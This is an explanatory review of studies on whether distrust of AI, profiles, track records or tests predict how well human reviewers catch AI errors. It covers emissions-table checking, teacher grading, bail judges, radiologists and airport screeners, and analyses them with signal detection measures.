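| Less favourable half | 68% | 37% | 66% | 0.80 | −0.08 |
| More favourable half | 61% | 35% | 63% | 0.68 | 0.06 |
| No attitude score | 63% | 37% | 63% | 0.66 | 0.00 |

(The reference participant is an Asian woman under 35 from the fastest quarter of participants. She was offered no bonus, saw three right values first and did not have to type corrections. The rates are different for other participants, but the gap is similar. For a white woman of the same age in the second-slowest quarter, d′ is 0.98 in the less favourable half and 0.86 in the other.)

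So the sceptics had a lower threshold for flagging and were also slightly better at telling right values from wrong ones. Their d′ was higher by 0.13, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.02 to 0.24 if the errors in the two coefficients are independent. This is fairly weak evidence of better discrimination, but there was none for hypothetical reviewer A, whose extra hits came entirely from flagging more.

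Most of the difference in accuracy seems to come from the sceptics' better ability to tell wrong values from right ones. If the favourable half had kept its own d′ but lowered its threshold to the sceptics' level, its accuracy would have risen by about 0.7 percentage points, while the actual gap was 3. Lowering the threshold would have helped only because more than half of the values were wrong. If errors were rare, the extra false alarms would reduce accuracy more.

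#### How useful would the questionnaire be?

The two halves differed in hit rate by about 7 percentage points. Individual miss rates had a standard deviation of about 26 points around the model's predictions, so the gap is 0.28 standard deviations. This corresponds to a correlation of about 0.18 between attitude and errors caught, near the top of the range of 0 to 0.2 that seemed a fair guess for trust questionnaires.

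The correlation with a reviewer's long-run performance is probably higher. Each participant faced only four errors, so one lucky guess could raise a participant's hit rate by 25 percentage points. Removing the variation expected from chance gives a correlation of perhaps 0.3, though this is a very rough estimate.

If the relationship is linear, appointing the most sceptical quarter of these participants would raise the average hit rate by about 6 points and the false-alarm rate by about 2. That would be a good result for a six-question questionnaire, if it also held among real applicants.

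#### Was attitude the strongest predictor?

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2026), as published in the Harvard Data Science Review in April 2026, calls attitudes the strongest predictor of performance, ahead of demographic factors. The coefficients in the dissertation only partly support this. The attitude gap in misses was larger than the gaps by sex or age, but less than half the gap between Black and Asian participants. The later analysis uses attitude quartiles instead of halves, and the most and least favourable quartiles may differ by more than the two halves do.

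Time spent on the task also made more difference than attitude. The reference participant, who is in the fastest quarter, missed 32% of the errors, while a similar participant in the second-slowest quarter missed 19%. Taking longer than that brought no further improvement, which helps explain why the plain correlation between time and accuracy was close to zero. An employer who wants to avoid missed errors might therefore learn more by checking who rushes than by asking people what they think of AI.

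### Two tables almost nobody understood

Detection depended far more on the type of error than on participants' attitudes. Participants caught 82% of the misspelt values and about 77% of the values from the wrong year or scope, but only 31% of the errors they had to understand the rules to spot.

Most participants (79%) also flagged one value that was correct. To see that it was correct, they had to know the difference between the two ways a table from the technology company BlackBerry reported Scope 2 emissions. Market-based figures take account of the electricity contracts a company has signed, while location-based figures use the average for the local grid.

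This one table probably accounts for most of the false alarms in the study. If the four wrong values were each of a different type, the average detection rate was about 67%. Overall accuracy was also about 67%, so the false-alarm rate must have been about 33%. The false-alarm rate for BlackBerry was 79%, which leaves an average of only about 10% for the other two correct values.

The d′ values of 0.7 to 0.8 therefore combine very different results on two kinds of table. On the ordinary tables, participants flagged about 79% of the wrong values and 10% of the right ones, for a d′ of about 2, which is quite good. On the two difficult tables, they flagged the value 31% of the time when it was wrong and 79% of the time when it was right, which would be a d′ of about −1.3, worse than chance.

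A sceptic who flagged both difficult values would have got one right and one wrong, while someone who understood emissions accounting would have got both right, whatever they thought of AI. Beck and colleagues recommend using people with suitable expertise where the task requires it, and acknowledge that the BlackBerry table was a poor choice for online workers.

It would help to know which tables the sceptics did better on. They raised about 8 more false alarms per 100 people in total across the three correct values, and all of these could have come from the BlackBerry table. If so, sceptics caught more errors without raising more false alarms on ordinary tables, which would make them considerably better reviewers than the averages suggest. If they were instead more suspicious of everything, the averages describe them fairly.

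### Typing a correction, early impressions and bonuses

Participants who had to type in corrections flagged fewer values. Beck and colleagues had expected this because survey respondents are known to learn to give answers that spare them follow-up questions. This group missed more errors but raised fewer false alarms, and their accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% compared with 66% for the others (p = 0.028). In the regressions, the difference in accuracy disappeared, but the drop in false alarms remained.

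Laziness may not be the only reason. Someone who has to supply the right number must search the table for it, and if the AI's value is correct, the search will often lead back to the same number. According to the dissertation's coefficients, the typing requirement lowers the reference participant's false-alarm rate from 37% to 32% and raises the miss rate from 32% to 34%, though the rise in misses is not statistically significant. The requirement changes people's readiness to flag almost as much as selecting them by attitude would, since it raises the threshold c by about 0.11 and the two attitude halves differ by 0.14.

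To avoid discouraging reviewers from flagging errors, an employer can split the job, as the researchers suggest. One group judges whether the values are right and another corrects the flagged ones, so reviewers don't create extra work for themselves by finding errors.

The quality of the AI's first three values made no meaningful difference to how people judged the other seven. Beck and colleagues suggest that participants may already have had firm opinions about AI, or may have judged each table afresh. Another possibility is that some participants never noticed the early errors. The procedure as described included no feedback, so a person who accepted three wrong values had no reason to think the AI was bad.

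The bonus didn't improve accuracy either. It was worth £0.75 to one participant in ten, or about 7.5 pence on average, so we can't conclude much about larger rewards. Beck and colleagues think people may already have been trying their best and that the difficulty of the tables held them back. Even with a bonus, people who didn't know the difference between two methods of emissions accounting couldn't learn it in the few minutes the task took.

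### Why might sceptics have done better?

The researchers assigned the screens and the bonus at random, but not people's attitudes to AI. The sceptics may have caught more errors because they distrusted the AI, or because they differed in some other way, such as being more diligent or better at reading tables.

Ability does not obviously explain why the sceptics caught more errors. Novotny and colleagues found that people who view AI favourably tend to have more digital competency, which should have helped them in this task. But digital competency is a broad measure, and someone who is good with apps can still read a table of emissions carelessly.

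Diligence is harder to rule out. The regressions compare people who spent similar amounts of time on the task, so the sceptics' advantage can't simply be due to working more slowly. But two people can spend 50 seconds on the same screen while one checks the row and column and the other answers a text message. A general habit of doubting claims, whether from a machine or a colleague, could also explain the data.

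The experiment can't separate these explanations because every participant checked values that supposedly came from an AI. Beck and colleagues regret having no comparison group that worked without suggestions. Attributing the same values to a human assistant would be an even more useful comparison. If sceptics still caught more errors, their advantage would have little to do with AI. Other experiments have not always found that people who distrust AI catch more of its errors, which is another reason to be careful about the cause.

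When hiring, an employer who only wants to predict who will catch errors can use any score that does so, even if it works because sceptics happen to be diligent. Why it works matters more when the employer tries to make existing reviewers more sceptical. If the sceptics caught more errors because they were diligent, a presentation about AI failures might only lower reviewers' threshold for flagging an error.

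#### The people without attitude scores

More than half of the participants in the task never answered the attitude questions. Beck and colleagues surveyed 3,187 people, who matched the US adult population on age, sex and ethnicity, and invited them all to do the task a week later. Only 1,230 (39%) completed it. To reach the number they needed, the researchers recruited another 1,554 people who had not taken the survey.

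These additional participants had accuracy and miss rates similar to those of the favourable quartiles. Beck and colleagues consider them a useful reference group because a company that posted the job without a survey would get similar people. This may mean that ordinary online workers are mostly favourable to AI, and that a company would gain by looking for sceptics.

But the additional participants resembled the favourable half only in their misses. Their false-alarm rate was as high as the sceptics', so their d′ was the lowest in the table. People who were simply fond of AI should have raised fewer false alarms. The figures fit at least as well with the idea that people who return for a second task a week later are slightly more careful than average, though the differences are small enough to be partly chance.

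If both carefulness and attitude affect who returns, the people who return could even show a link between attitude and performance that doesn't exist among everyone surveyed. Suppose half of the sceptics and half of the favourable people in the survey are careful. Careful people return 45% of the time whatever their attitude. Careless people return 41% of the time if they like AI but only 25% if they don't, perhaps because technology enthusiasts take on more online tasks. Overall, 39% return, as in the study.

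Among those who return, 64% of the sceptics are careful, compared with 52% of the favourable people. If careful people catch 75% of errors and careless people catch 50%, the returning sceptics will catch 66% and the returning favourable people 63%, a gap of 3 points even though attitude and care were unrelated in the original group. The observed gap was about 7 points, so this selection effect would have to be considerably stronger to explain all of it. The researchers have attitude scores for everyone they surveyed, including those who never came back, so they could at least check whether sceptics returned at a different rate.

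### What the researchers recommend

Beck and colleagues recommend a diverse group of reviewers rather than only sceptics. Ideally, they write, a project would measure the relevant attitudes before choosing the group. Often nobody knows beforehand which attitudes matter, or there is no time for a survey. In those cases, they recommend recruiting a large and varied group and recording demographic characteristics, which may be connected to unmeasured attitudes.

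This is sensible advice for a project that doesn't know which mistakes will be serious, because a mixed group avoids committing to either a high or a low threshold. But every participant worked alone, so the experiment did not test whether a mixed panel would catch more errors than a uniform one. The answer would also depend on how the panel made decisions. If one flag is enough to reject an output, adding a single very suspicious member could produce many false alarms, whereas under a majority vote that person would rarely change the result.

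The researchers also worry that AI researchers, who probably view AI more favourably than most people, may overlook errors when they check AI outputs. As evidence of this favourable view, they cite a 2022 study by Birhane and colleagues of the values expressed in machine learning research, which is indirect evidence about researchers' attitudes. They also assume that a pattern among online workers holds among specialists. But AI researchers know much more than online workers about how these systems fail, and on the hardest tables in this experiment, knowledge mattered far more than attitude. An AI laboratory could test the worry directly by giving its own staff and outsiders with similar expertise the same outputs, with planted errors among them.

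## Experiments that separate distrust of AI from catching its errors

Everyone in Beck and colleagues' experiment checked values that supposedly came from an AI. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed teachers the same wrong mark on a student's work, but told some that an AI had given it and others that a colleague had. On average the teachers had a low opinion of AI as a grader, yet when the mark was too harsh, they corrected it less if they thought it came from an AI.

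### Greek teachers and a mark of 5 out of 10

Goulas and colleagues recruited 1,339 teachers in Greece for an online survey that took about seven minutes. Each teacher saw one exercise in their own subject, with five answers already labelled correct or incorrect and a mark of 5 out of 10. In the harsh version, four answers were correct, so the work deserved 8. In the lenient version, only one was correct, so it deserved 2. The researchers randomised both the version each teacher saw and whether the 5 was attributed to a colleague or to an algorithmic grading system. The teachers then gave their own mark, and the researchers measured how far it was from the deserved one.

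| Deserved mark | Supposed source of the 5 | Average distance from the deserved mark | Approximate average mark given |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Colleague | 1.38 | 6.6 |
| 8 | AI | 1.58 | 6.4 |
| 2 | Colleague | 1.93 | 3.9 |
| 2 | AI | 1.81 | 3.8 |

(The last column assumes that nobody went past the deserved mark.)

In the harsh version, the AI label increased the distance by 0.30 points after adjustment for the teachers' characteristics (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.50), which the researchers report as a 22% increase. The unadjusted difference between the two averages is smaller, at 0.20 points or 14%. If every teacher had either kept the 5 or restored the 8, an effect of 0.30 would mean that ten more teachers in every hundred kept the 5.

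In the lenient version, the label made no detectable difference. The estimate is −0.11, with an interval from −0.63 to 0.41, so an effect as large as the one for harsh marks is still possible.

The mark of 5 influenced teachers much more than its supposed source did. Teachers could work out the deserved mark by counting ticks, yet they raised a colleague's harsh 5 only about halfway to 8 and lowered a colleague's lenient 5 only about a third of the way to 2. Some may have disagreed that one correct answer in five is worth exactly 2. The effect of the label was similar, though, when the researchers moved the deserved mark up or down by a point.

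#### Deference or stricter marking?

Goulas and colleagues conclude that teachers defer to an AI when it is harsh. The averages could also mean that teachers gave lower marks whenever they thought an AI was involved. A lower mark is further from 8 but closer to 2, so the same increase in strictness would look like deference in the harsh version and good correction in the lenient one. The researchers found a significant difference between the two versions when they analysed them together, but a uniform drop in marks would also produce that difference. The estimate for the lenient version is too imprecise to show which explanation is right.

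Goulas and Megalokonomou (2024) preregistered the experiment under the title *Understanding teacher perceptions of AI grading recommendations*. The public entry describes 600 participants and a comparison of the two labels, but does not mention harsh or lenient errors. They may therefore not have predicted the contrast between the two kinds of error, which is another reason to replicate the experiment.

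### How teachers rated the AI

Press accounts disagree about what the teachers thought of the AI. Monash University, where Megalokonomou works, headlined its announcement *Study finds people more likely to trust AI than humans*. In Dolan's *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes* (2026), however, Megalokonomou says that teachers rated the AI as less fair, less competent and less accountable than a colleague. But a few paragraphs later, Dolan writes that teachers credited the harsh AI with high ability and responsibility.

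The ratings in the paper only partly support Megalokonomou's explanation, quoted in Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, that when AI is strict, "people read that as competence." After giving their own mark, teachers rated the original grader's ability, fairness, intent, responsibility and comprehension from −5 to +5. They rated the AI's ability below the colleague's whether the original mark was harsh or lenient, but the gap was smaller when it was harsh. Goulas and colleagues also report that teachers rated the AI about the same in both cases and changed their ratings only for the colleague, so the gap seems to have narrowed because teachers thought less of a harsh colleague.

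The claim about high ability comes from the paper's mediation analysis, which estimates how much of the label's effect runs through each rating. For ability, the estimate is how much the AI label changes the ability rating, multiplied by how much the distance from the deserved mark changes with that rating. In the harsh version the product is +0.218. Goulas and colleagues take this to mean that teachers saw the AI as more able and therefore left its mark unchanged.

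This can't be right if teachers saw the AI as less able, as the same paper reports. The first number is then negative, so the product is positive only if the second is negative too. That means teachers who thought more highly of the grader must have corrected the harsh mark *more*.

One possible reason is that some teachers are generous to everybody, giving students higher marks and graders kinder ratings. Their marks would then be closer to 8 in the harsh version and further from 2 in the lenient version. The prediction for the lenient version matches the paper, which reports that higher ratings went with larger errors in that version. The researchers adjusted for generosity, but they measured it with a single earlier exercise.

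So the experiment is weak evidence that people who think an AI is competent accept more of its errors, although the paper's summary presents it as showing this. Participants also gave their ratings after the marking, so leaving a mark unchanged may have raised the ratings.

### A sceptical group is not a group of sceptics

Megalokonomou told Dolan that the teachers' distrust "didn't make them more vigilant". This may be true of the teachers as a group, but it doesn't show whether the more distrustful teachers were less vigilant than the others.

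At the end of the survey, the teachers answered general questions about AI grading on the same scale from −5 to +5. Their average was 0.03 for whether AI can grade fairly, −1.03 for whether they would be willing to let it grade, and −1.33 for whether it would be ethical. The standard deviation was about 3. If the answers on willingness were roughly bell-shaped, more than a third of the teachers were at least slightly in favour, and those teachers could account for all the extra deference to the AI.

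The researchers have made their anonymised data available, so someone should be able to check this by comparing sceptical and favourable teachers among those who saw the AI label. However, the teachers answered the attitude questions after the marking task.

The subgroup results suggest that teachers who viewed AI favourably may have deferred to it more, which would fit the ordinary view that trust leads to acceptance. In the harsh version, the AI label had an effect of 0.46 points among teachers under 51, 0.44 among those with a postgraduate degree and 0.49 among those who considered themselves good with technology. The effect was close to zero among older teachers, those with only a bachelor's degree and those less confident with technology. The teachers who deferred most may also have liked AI most, since Novotny and colleagues found that people with more digital competency tend to view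 it more favourably.

The researchers urge caution about these comparisons because some of the confidence intervals overlap. The technology measure is also a self-rating, so it probably reflects confidence more than skill. At least half of the teachers gave themselves 4 or 5 out of 5.

An employer couldn't use this task to choose reviewers, because each teacher marked only one exercise and the 5 was always wrong.

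### Lessons in doubting AI

If distrust helps people catch errors, making them more distrustful should improve their checking. Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, tested an intervention of this kind on students in their last year of secondary school. They randomly chose some students to read a text about how ChatGPT works, its limits and how to use it properly. The students then solved maths puzzles with recommendations from ChatGPT, half of which were wrong.

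Students adopted the wrong recommendations 52.1% of the time, and the lesson did not significantly reduce this. However, students who had read the lesson ignored more of the correct advice, according to the University of Warwick's summary of the experiment.

If the lesson had only lowered the students' threshold for rejecting advice, they should have rejected more of the wrong advice too. Suppose that without the lesson students reject 48% of the wrong recommendations and 10% of the right ones (the 10% is invented), which gives a d′ of 1.23. If d′ stays the same and their threshold falls until they reject 20% of the right ones, they should also reject about 65% of the wrong ones. The students rejected more right advice but not clearly more wrong advice, which suggests that the lesson made them slightly worse at telling the two apart, or that the experiment was too small to detect a modest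 increase in rejections of wrong advice.

Distrust also makes little difference on puzzles. A student who can solve the puzzle will notice a wrong answer without being suspicious of ChatGPT, and suspicion won't give the other students a better answer.

Tobias Peters and Ingrid Scharlau got a similar result with images. Participants classified images, in one case geometric shapes, with advice from an AI that the researchers made less accurate as the experiment went on. According to TRR 318, the German research group that ran the project, asking participants to be sceptical did not improve their performance and tended to make it worse.

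People can often reject good advice from AI. In *Do Students Rely on AI?* (2025), a field study of students who used ChatGPT for quiz problems, students ignored a correct suggestion and answered wrongly in 46 of about 315 attempts, and followed an incorrect suggestion to a wrong answer in 13. The researchers take this as a sign that students did not over-rely on AI, but the raw counts can't show that. If ChatGPT was right nine times out of ten, students had nine times as many chances to ignore good advice as to follow bad advice.

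#### A workshop with practice

Practice may help more than reading. Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (*Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, 2026) gave pupils aged 13 to 15 at a French school a two-hour workshop on how chatbots work and fail. In small groups, the pupils predicted whether a prompt would get a satisfactory answer, tried it, judged the answer and revised the prompt if necessary.

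Two days later, 76 of these pupils and 40 who had not attended solved six science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, which pupils could use or replace with their own. Half of the suggested prompts left out information that the chatbot needed.

| Pupils | Rejected the poor prompts | Rejected the good prompts | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workshop | 49% | 26% | 0.62 | 0.35 |
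| No workshop | 33% | 21% | 0.38 | 0.62 |

These group rates suggest that the workshop made pupils more willing to reject prompts and perhaps also better at telling the two kinds apart. Clerc and colleagues also calculated d′ for each pupil, and the averages, 0.53 and 0.28, did not differ significantly. Each pupil judged only three prompts of each kind, so individual scores are very noisy.

(The researchers found no difference in response bias, but they measured bias with β, whose logarithm is c multiplied by d′. That product is nearly the same in both groups, 0.21 and 0.24, even though their thresholds differ.)

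Pupils from the workshop were also more likely to ask the chatbot a further question after using a poor prompt, doing so 59% of the time, compared with 28% for the others. Their final answers scored 11.4 out of 20 on average, compared with 10.3 for the others. However, the researchers had to assign whole classes by timetable, and 27 pupils who attended the workshop missed the test, so the groups may have differed to begin with.

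Before the problems, all the pupils had filled in a 24-item questionnaire on generative AI, covering their attitude to it, their trust in it and how useful they found it. The scores correlated at 0.01 with pupils' final marks and did not reliably predict any of the checking behaviours. With 116 pupils, the 95% interval around that correlation is roughly −0.17 to 0.19, which is consistent with a weak link but not a strong one. Nobody has validated the questionnaire for this age group, and its total score mixes trust with things like ease of use.

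In an earlier study with similar tasks by Abdelghani and colleagues, pupils with more positive attitudes to AI were worse at distinguishing good prompts from poor ones, according to Clerc and colleagues. The later study by Clerc and colleagues, from the same research group, did not find this link.

### Telling AI text from human text

Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025), in *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, showed 254 Czech speakers 17 pairs of short texts. In each pair, a person and GPT-4o had each continued the same passage, and participants had to say which continuation was the human's. Everyone therefore had to label exactly one text in each pair as artificial, however suspicious of AI they were, so their threshold for flagging texts couldn't affect their score.

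Participants first rated their agreement with nine statements about AI, such as whether it poses a risk to human safety. Milička and colleagues expected people with more positive attitudes to do better, but found no systematic link in either direction.

In each of the experiment's two groups, only one statement was significantly related to accuracy. With nine statements and two groups, we would expect about one such result by chance. People who preferred to avoid AI for important writing did slightly better in one group, but in the other the estimate had the opposite sign.

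The other result is harder to explain by chance (p < 0.001). In the group that received no feedback, people who believed more strongly that AI produces grammatically correct texts were more accurate. Their odds of a right answer were about 26% higher for each extra point of agreement on the seven-point scale. This belief is about what AI texts look like, so someone who dislikes AI could also hold it, and it was largely true of the texts in the experiment.

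The result doesn't contradict Beck and colleagues' finding that sceptics caught more errors in emissions tables, because the tasks are so different. A reviewer usually knows that an output came from an AI and has to decide whether it is right. Identifying a text as AI-written doesn't show whether it is accurate. The Czech participants also had no source to compare the texts with, whereas Beck and colleagues' participants had the table.

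Feedback made a much clearer difference than attitudes did. Participants who learned after each pair whether they had been right improved as they went along and chose correctly 65.1% of the time, compared with 55.4% for those who had to wait until the end. Without feedback, people did worst when they felt most certain. Many assumed that the more readable text was the human one, although they found the AI's text more readable about 70% of the time. A reviewer with a mistaken idea of what AI errors look like could have the same problem, and more suspicion would not correct it.

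### From doubting AI to doubting one answer

*Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a May 2025 survey of 1,503 people in the United States. In it, 70% said that generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes, and about three quarters of those who answered a question on checking said that they check its output at least some of the time. These checking habits are self-reported, and the survey did not measure whether people find the errors.

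Several steps separate a general belief like this from a corrected error. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, a review of how people respond to false information from chatbots, distinguish three: a person has to recognise that a particular response may be wrong, check it against another source, and let the result affect the decision. People can fail at any of these. The Greek teachers didn't have to do the checking themselves because they had a checklist, but many still gave a mark too close to 5.

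Researchers rarely measure scepticism, verification and reliance together. Blanchard and colleagues' table classifies all 18 of its studies as examining reliance, but only six as examining verification and two as examining scepticism. None examines both scepticism and verification. So when people follow less AI advice after a warning, it is often unclear whether they checked the advice more or just rejected more of it.

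The studies in the review suggest that general doubt about AI often does not reduce the influence of its specific outputs. In one, Spearing and colleagues found that measures drawing attention to the source of information made people more sceptical of AI in general but did not significantly reduce the influence of specific AI-generated misinformation. In another, Kıyak and colleagues found that the standard warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how far medical students followed its diagnostic advice.

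More specific information looks more promising. Cabrera and colleagues told people where a particular AI system tended to fail, which improved error detection and appropriate reliance in three domains. Blanchard and colleagues consider the evidence for this approach limited so far, and they found no study that compared error-prone and safer kinds of content in the same experiment.

Knowing what a system tends to get wrong could help reviewers because their time is limited. A reviewer might have 100 outputs, 10 of them wrong, and time to check only 20 properly. General distrust of AI is no reason to pick one output over another, and checking 20 at random would turn up about two of the errors. But if the reviewer knows that the system often gets dates wrong, and the 20 outputs with dates contain seven of the 10 errors, checking those 20 could turn up all seven, even if the reviewer thinks highly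 of AI.

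## Radiologists, bail judges and airport screeners: selecting by profile, record or test

An employer can also choose reviewers without asking what they think of AI. A CV lists a candidate's experience and training, past decisions may show how often they were right, and a test can show how many errors they catch. Studies of radiologists, bail judges and airport screeners give some idea of how well each method works.

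### Experience didn't show which radiologists gain from AI

*Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (Yu, Moehring and colleagues, 2024) compared how 140 radiologists read chest X-rays with and without an AI's predictions. The radiologists estimated the probability of each of 15 findings, such as a lesion, on a scale from 0 to 100, and the researchers measured how far each estimate was from a reference value. A radiologist's gain from AI is how many points this error fell with the AI's help.

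When the researchers sorted radiologists by their actual gains with AI, the top half had improved by 0.47 points on average and the bottom half had got worse by 0.36. For comparison, radiologists' average errors without AI ranged from about 6 to 14 points.

A useful profile would identify in advance the half of radiologists who gain most. The researchers had 136 radiologists' answers about their years of experience, specialisation in chest imaging and previous use of AI tools. A model combining these answers did not do this. The radiologists predicted to gain more improved by 0.07 points, and the others by 0.09. But the estimates are imprecise. If they are independent, the true gap could still be about 0.4 points in the predicted direction, half the gap a perfect predictor would produce.

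Yu and colleagues also tested whether weaker radiologists gain more from AI, and found no reliable link between a radiologist's error without AI and the gain from it. They had to measure the two on different patients to avoid creating a false link. A radiologist who has bad luck on the cases without AI will have an unusually high error on them, and will probably do better on the next measurement even if the AI doesn't help. When the researchers used all the cases for both measurements, each extra point of error without AI appeared to add about 0.3 points of gain.

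An employer could make the same mistake by picking the candidates with the best test scores and then using those scores as proof that the selection worked. The top scorers were partly lucky, so their next scores will be lower on average.

An excellent radiologist may gain nothing from AI because there is little left to improve, but would still be a good reviewer to appoint. If gains are unrelated to skill, radiologists who make smaller errors alone will tend to make smaller errors with AI, which is an argument for testing unaided skill. The radiologists did worse when the AI's predictions were inaccurate. The measure of gain averages over good and bad predictions, so it can't identify the people who resisted the bad ones.

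Other studies of experience have mixed results. In *The virtual reference radiologist*, the least experienced radiologists gained most from AI, but the overall rise in accuracy, from 75.4% to 78.3%, was not statistically significant. A meta-analysis of breast imaging, *Deep Learning Algorithms Versus Radiologists in Digital Breast Tomosynthesis*, found no significant gain for junior or senior radiologists. Another, *Diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted versus independent physician interpretation for bone fractures*, measured doctors' accuracy with AI rather than their gain from it. Juniors were significantly less accurate than seniors after adjustment for the type of scan (p = 0.005), but not before (p = 0.165). Seniority may therefore help predict final accuracy even if it doesn't predict who benefits.

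In a more recent experiment, reported in *AI adoption by human experts*, Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026) gave 372 Danish primary care physicians descriptions of patients with possible urinary tract infections. Each physician made a diagnosis, then received a test result and could revise it. For some, the result was presented as an AI prediction, and for others as a familiar dipstick test with the same accuracy. Physicians changed their beliefs 41% less in response to the AI, and about a third largely ignored it.

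The doctors who ignored the AI used less technology in their clinics but had similar clinical practice and prescribing records to the others. An employer could perhaps guess whether candidates will ignore an AI from their use of technology, but this wouldn't identify better or worse doctors by those measures. The doctors willing to use the AI treated positive and negative results as equally informative when they weren't, and if they saw the AI's result along with another that added nothing new, they counted the same evidence twice.

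### Open-minded and overconfident people

A profile can also include how people think. Cau and Spano (2025), in *Beyond Awareness*, measured need for cognition (a liking for mentally demanding activities) and actively open-minded thinking (which includes weighing evidence against a favoured belief and considering other people's opinions). They also compared participants' confidence in their answers with how often they were right.

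In the first study, 128 people did 20 income prediction tasks without AI and received feedback on their answers and their confidence. Neither need for cognition nor open-minded thinking made a difference to accuracy. In the second study, 159 people did the same, then did 20 more tasks either alone or with one of two kinds of AI assistance. People with a high need for cognition had a higher opinion of their own abilities but were no more accurate. Those who scored high on open-minded thinking were more accurate in the later tasks.

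This result is somewhat promising for open-minded thinking, but the open-minded participants also agreed with the AI more and rejected less of its good advice. Agreeing more often raises accuracy when an AI is usually right, but it doesn't help a reviewer catch the AI's errors. Open-minded people had no advantage in the first study, which suggests that they weren't simply better at the task.

The confidence test would be little use for sorting candidates, at least in this form. It classed 90.6% of participants in the first study as overconfident and 0.8% as underconfident, leaving fewer than one in ten as well calibrated. Twenty tasks are also too few to measure a person's accuracy precisely. Someone who is right 70% of the time in the long run will quite often score 60% or 80%.

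After people were told about their overconfidence, their accuracy and confidence improved in later tasks only if they had AI assistance. Cau and Spano attribute this improvement to people aligning excessively with the AI rather than assessing its advice critically.

### Judging the judges by their record

In one large city in the mid-Atlantic United States, bail judges decide whether defendants go home before trial or wait in jail. An algorithm gives each defendant risk scores from 1 to 6 and recommends release or detention, but the judge can override it. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) analysed 37,855 cases that 62 judges handled between October 2016 and March 2020. The judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release, 54% of the recommendations to detain, and 18% overall.

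By law, these judges must minimise misconduct before trial (a missed court date or a new arrest) while releasing most defendants. By this standard, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm would have done alone, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of all the judges would have done better by choosing at random which recommendations to override. On average, overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%.

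#### Separating skill from strictness

Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge releases 83% of defendants, the comparison is with the 83% whom the algorithm rates as safest. Ranking the judges by misconduct among the people they released would be unfair, because a strict judge who releases only the safest defendants will have a low misconduct rate even with little skill. Matching the release rates has much the same purpose as separating discrimination from the threshold, because a judge who differs from the algorithm only in strictness gets the same result.

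The comparison requires information that nobody has. Some of the people the algorithm would have released were in jail because the judge detained them, so their behaviour on release is unknown. The researchers estimated it in three steps:

- The court assigns judges to shifts in rotation, so judges who work at similar times see similar defendants. Any difference in their results should come from the judges.
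- Among defendants below a given risk score, some judges release nearly everyone and others release fewer. The researchers looked at how misconduct rises with the release rate and extended the trend to a judge who releases everybody below that score. This gives the misconduct rate the algorithm would have had.
- They repeated this for many risk scores, so that they could match each judge's actual release rate.

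The estimate of 90% relies on that extended trend, but the results were similar when the researchers drew the trend in other ways or used other definitions of misconduct. Without the rotation of judges, the records would have been almost useless. The share of judges who do worse than the algorithm could have been anywhere from 0% to 98%, depending on whether the researchers assumed that all the detained defendants would have behaved well or that all would have misbehaved.

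Showing that most judges do badly is also much easier than identifying which ones. The average judge had about 610 cases and released roughly 500 people. With a misconduct rate of around 16%, the 95% margin of error on one judge's rate is about 3.2 percentage points, which is larger than the average shortfall of 2.4. Angelova and colleagues allow for this noise when they estimate the shares of good and bad judges, but a court choosing the few judges with the best records would still pick some who had just been lucky.

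#### What set the best judges apart

The successful judges resembled the others in demographics, political affiliation and years of experience, and were spread evenly across strict and lenient judges. They also overrode the algorithm about as often as the others did, and for similar-looking defendants, so a court would not have found them by preferring judges who often disagreed with it. Hoffman, Kahn and Li found in 2018 that hiring managers with high override rates ended up with worse hires, according to Angelova and colleagues' summary.

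The one difference in background was that the successful judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. But there were only about six of them (10% of 62), and the researchers compared several characteristics, so an employer shouldn't give this difference much weight.

Judges differed more in how they used information the algorithm didn't have, such as notes about a defendant's mental health. The less successful judges gave too much weight to details that predict little, such as an out-of-state address, and too little to aggravating factors that predict more. They also overreacted to memorable events. After hearing a case in which a defendant on release had been arrested for a serious violent offence, they detained more low-risk people, with no detectable reduction in misconduct.

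In a survey, the less successful judges gave far more weight to demographic factors such as race, while the successful ones gave more to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources. These are self-reports, but they fit the court data reasonably well. An employer could therefore ask candidates which facts would justify an override, instead of whether they trust the algorithm.

Few employers could copy this method, because they would need hundreds of decisions per person, a fair allocation of cases and a way to find out later who was right. A company that rejects an applicant on a reviewer's advice, for example, never learns how that person would have done the job.

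### A test for airport screeners

Airport screeners check X-ray images of bags for prohibited items. During rush hours they have about four seconds per bag. In 2006, Hardmeier, Hofer and Schwaninger reported on the X-Ray Object Recognition Test, which measures whether people can find a familiar object when it is at an odd angle, partly hidden or in a crowded bag.

The test consists of 256 black-and-white X-ray images of bags, each shown for four seconds. Each bag appears twice, once with a gun or knife and once without. Guns and knives are familiar objects, so people with no experience of X-ray images can take the test. The score reflects both hits and false alarms.

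To see whether the scores predict performance at work, the researchers used threat image projection, software that adds a picture of a weapon or bomb to the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag and afterwards notifies the screener that the threat was fictional. The test scores of 86 screeners correlated at 0.41 with how well they detected these threats over 17 months. The trade magazine Airport (2003) noted that many tests correlate at only around 0.30 with real-world behaviour. The 0.41 is also well above the 0 to 0.2 that seemed a reasonable guess for trust questionnaires.

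The average candidate in the earlier hypothetical pool catches 60 errors out of 100. If the correlation applies to errors caught, appointing the top quarter on a test with this correlation would raise the average to about 65.

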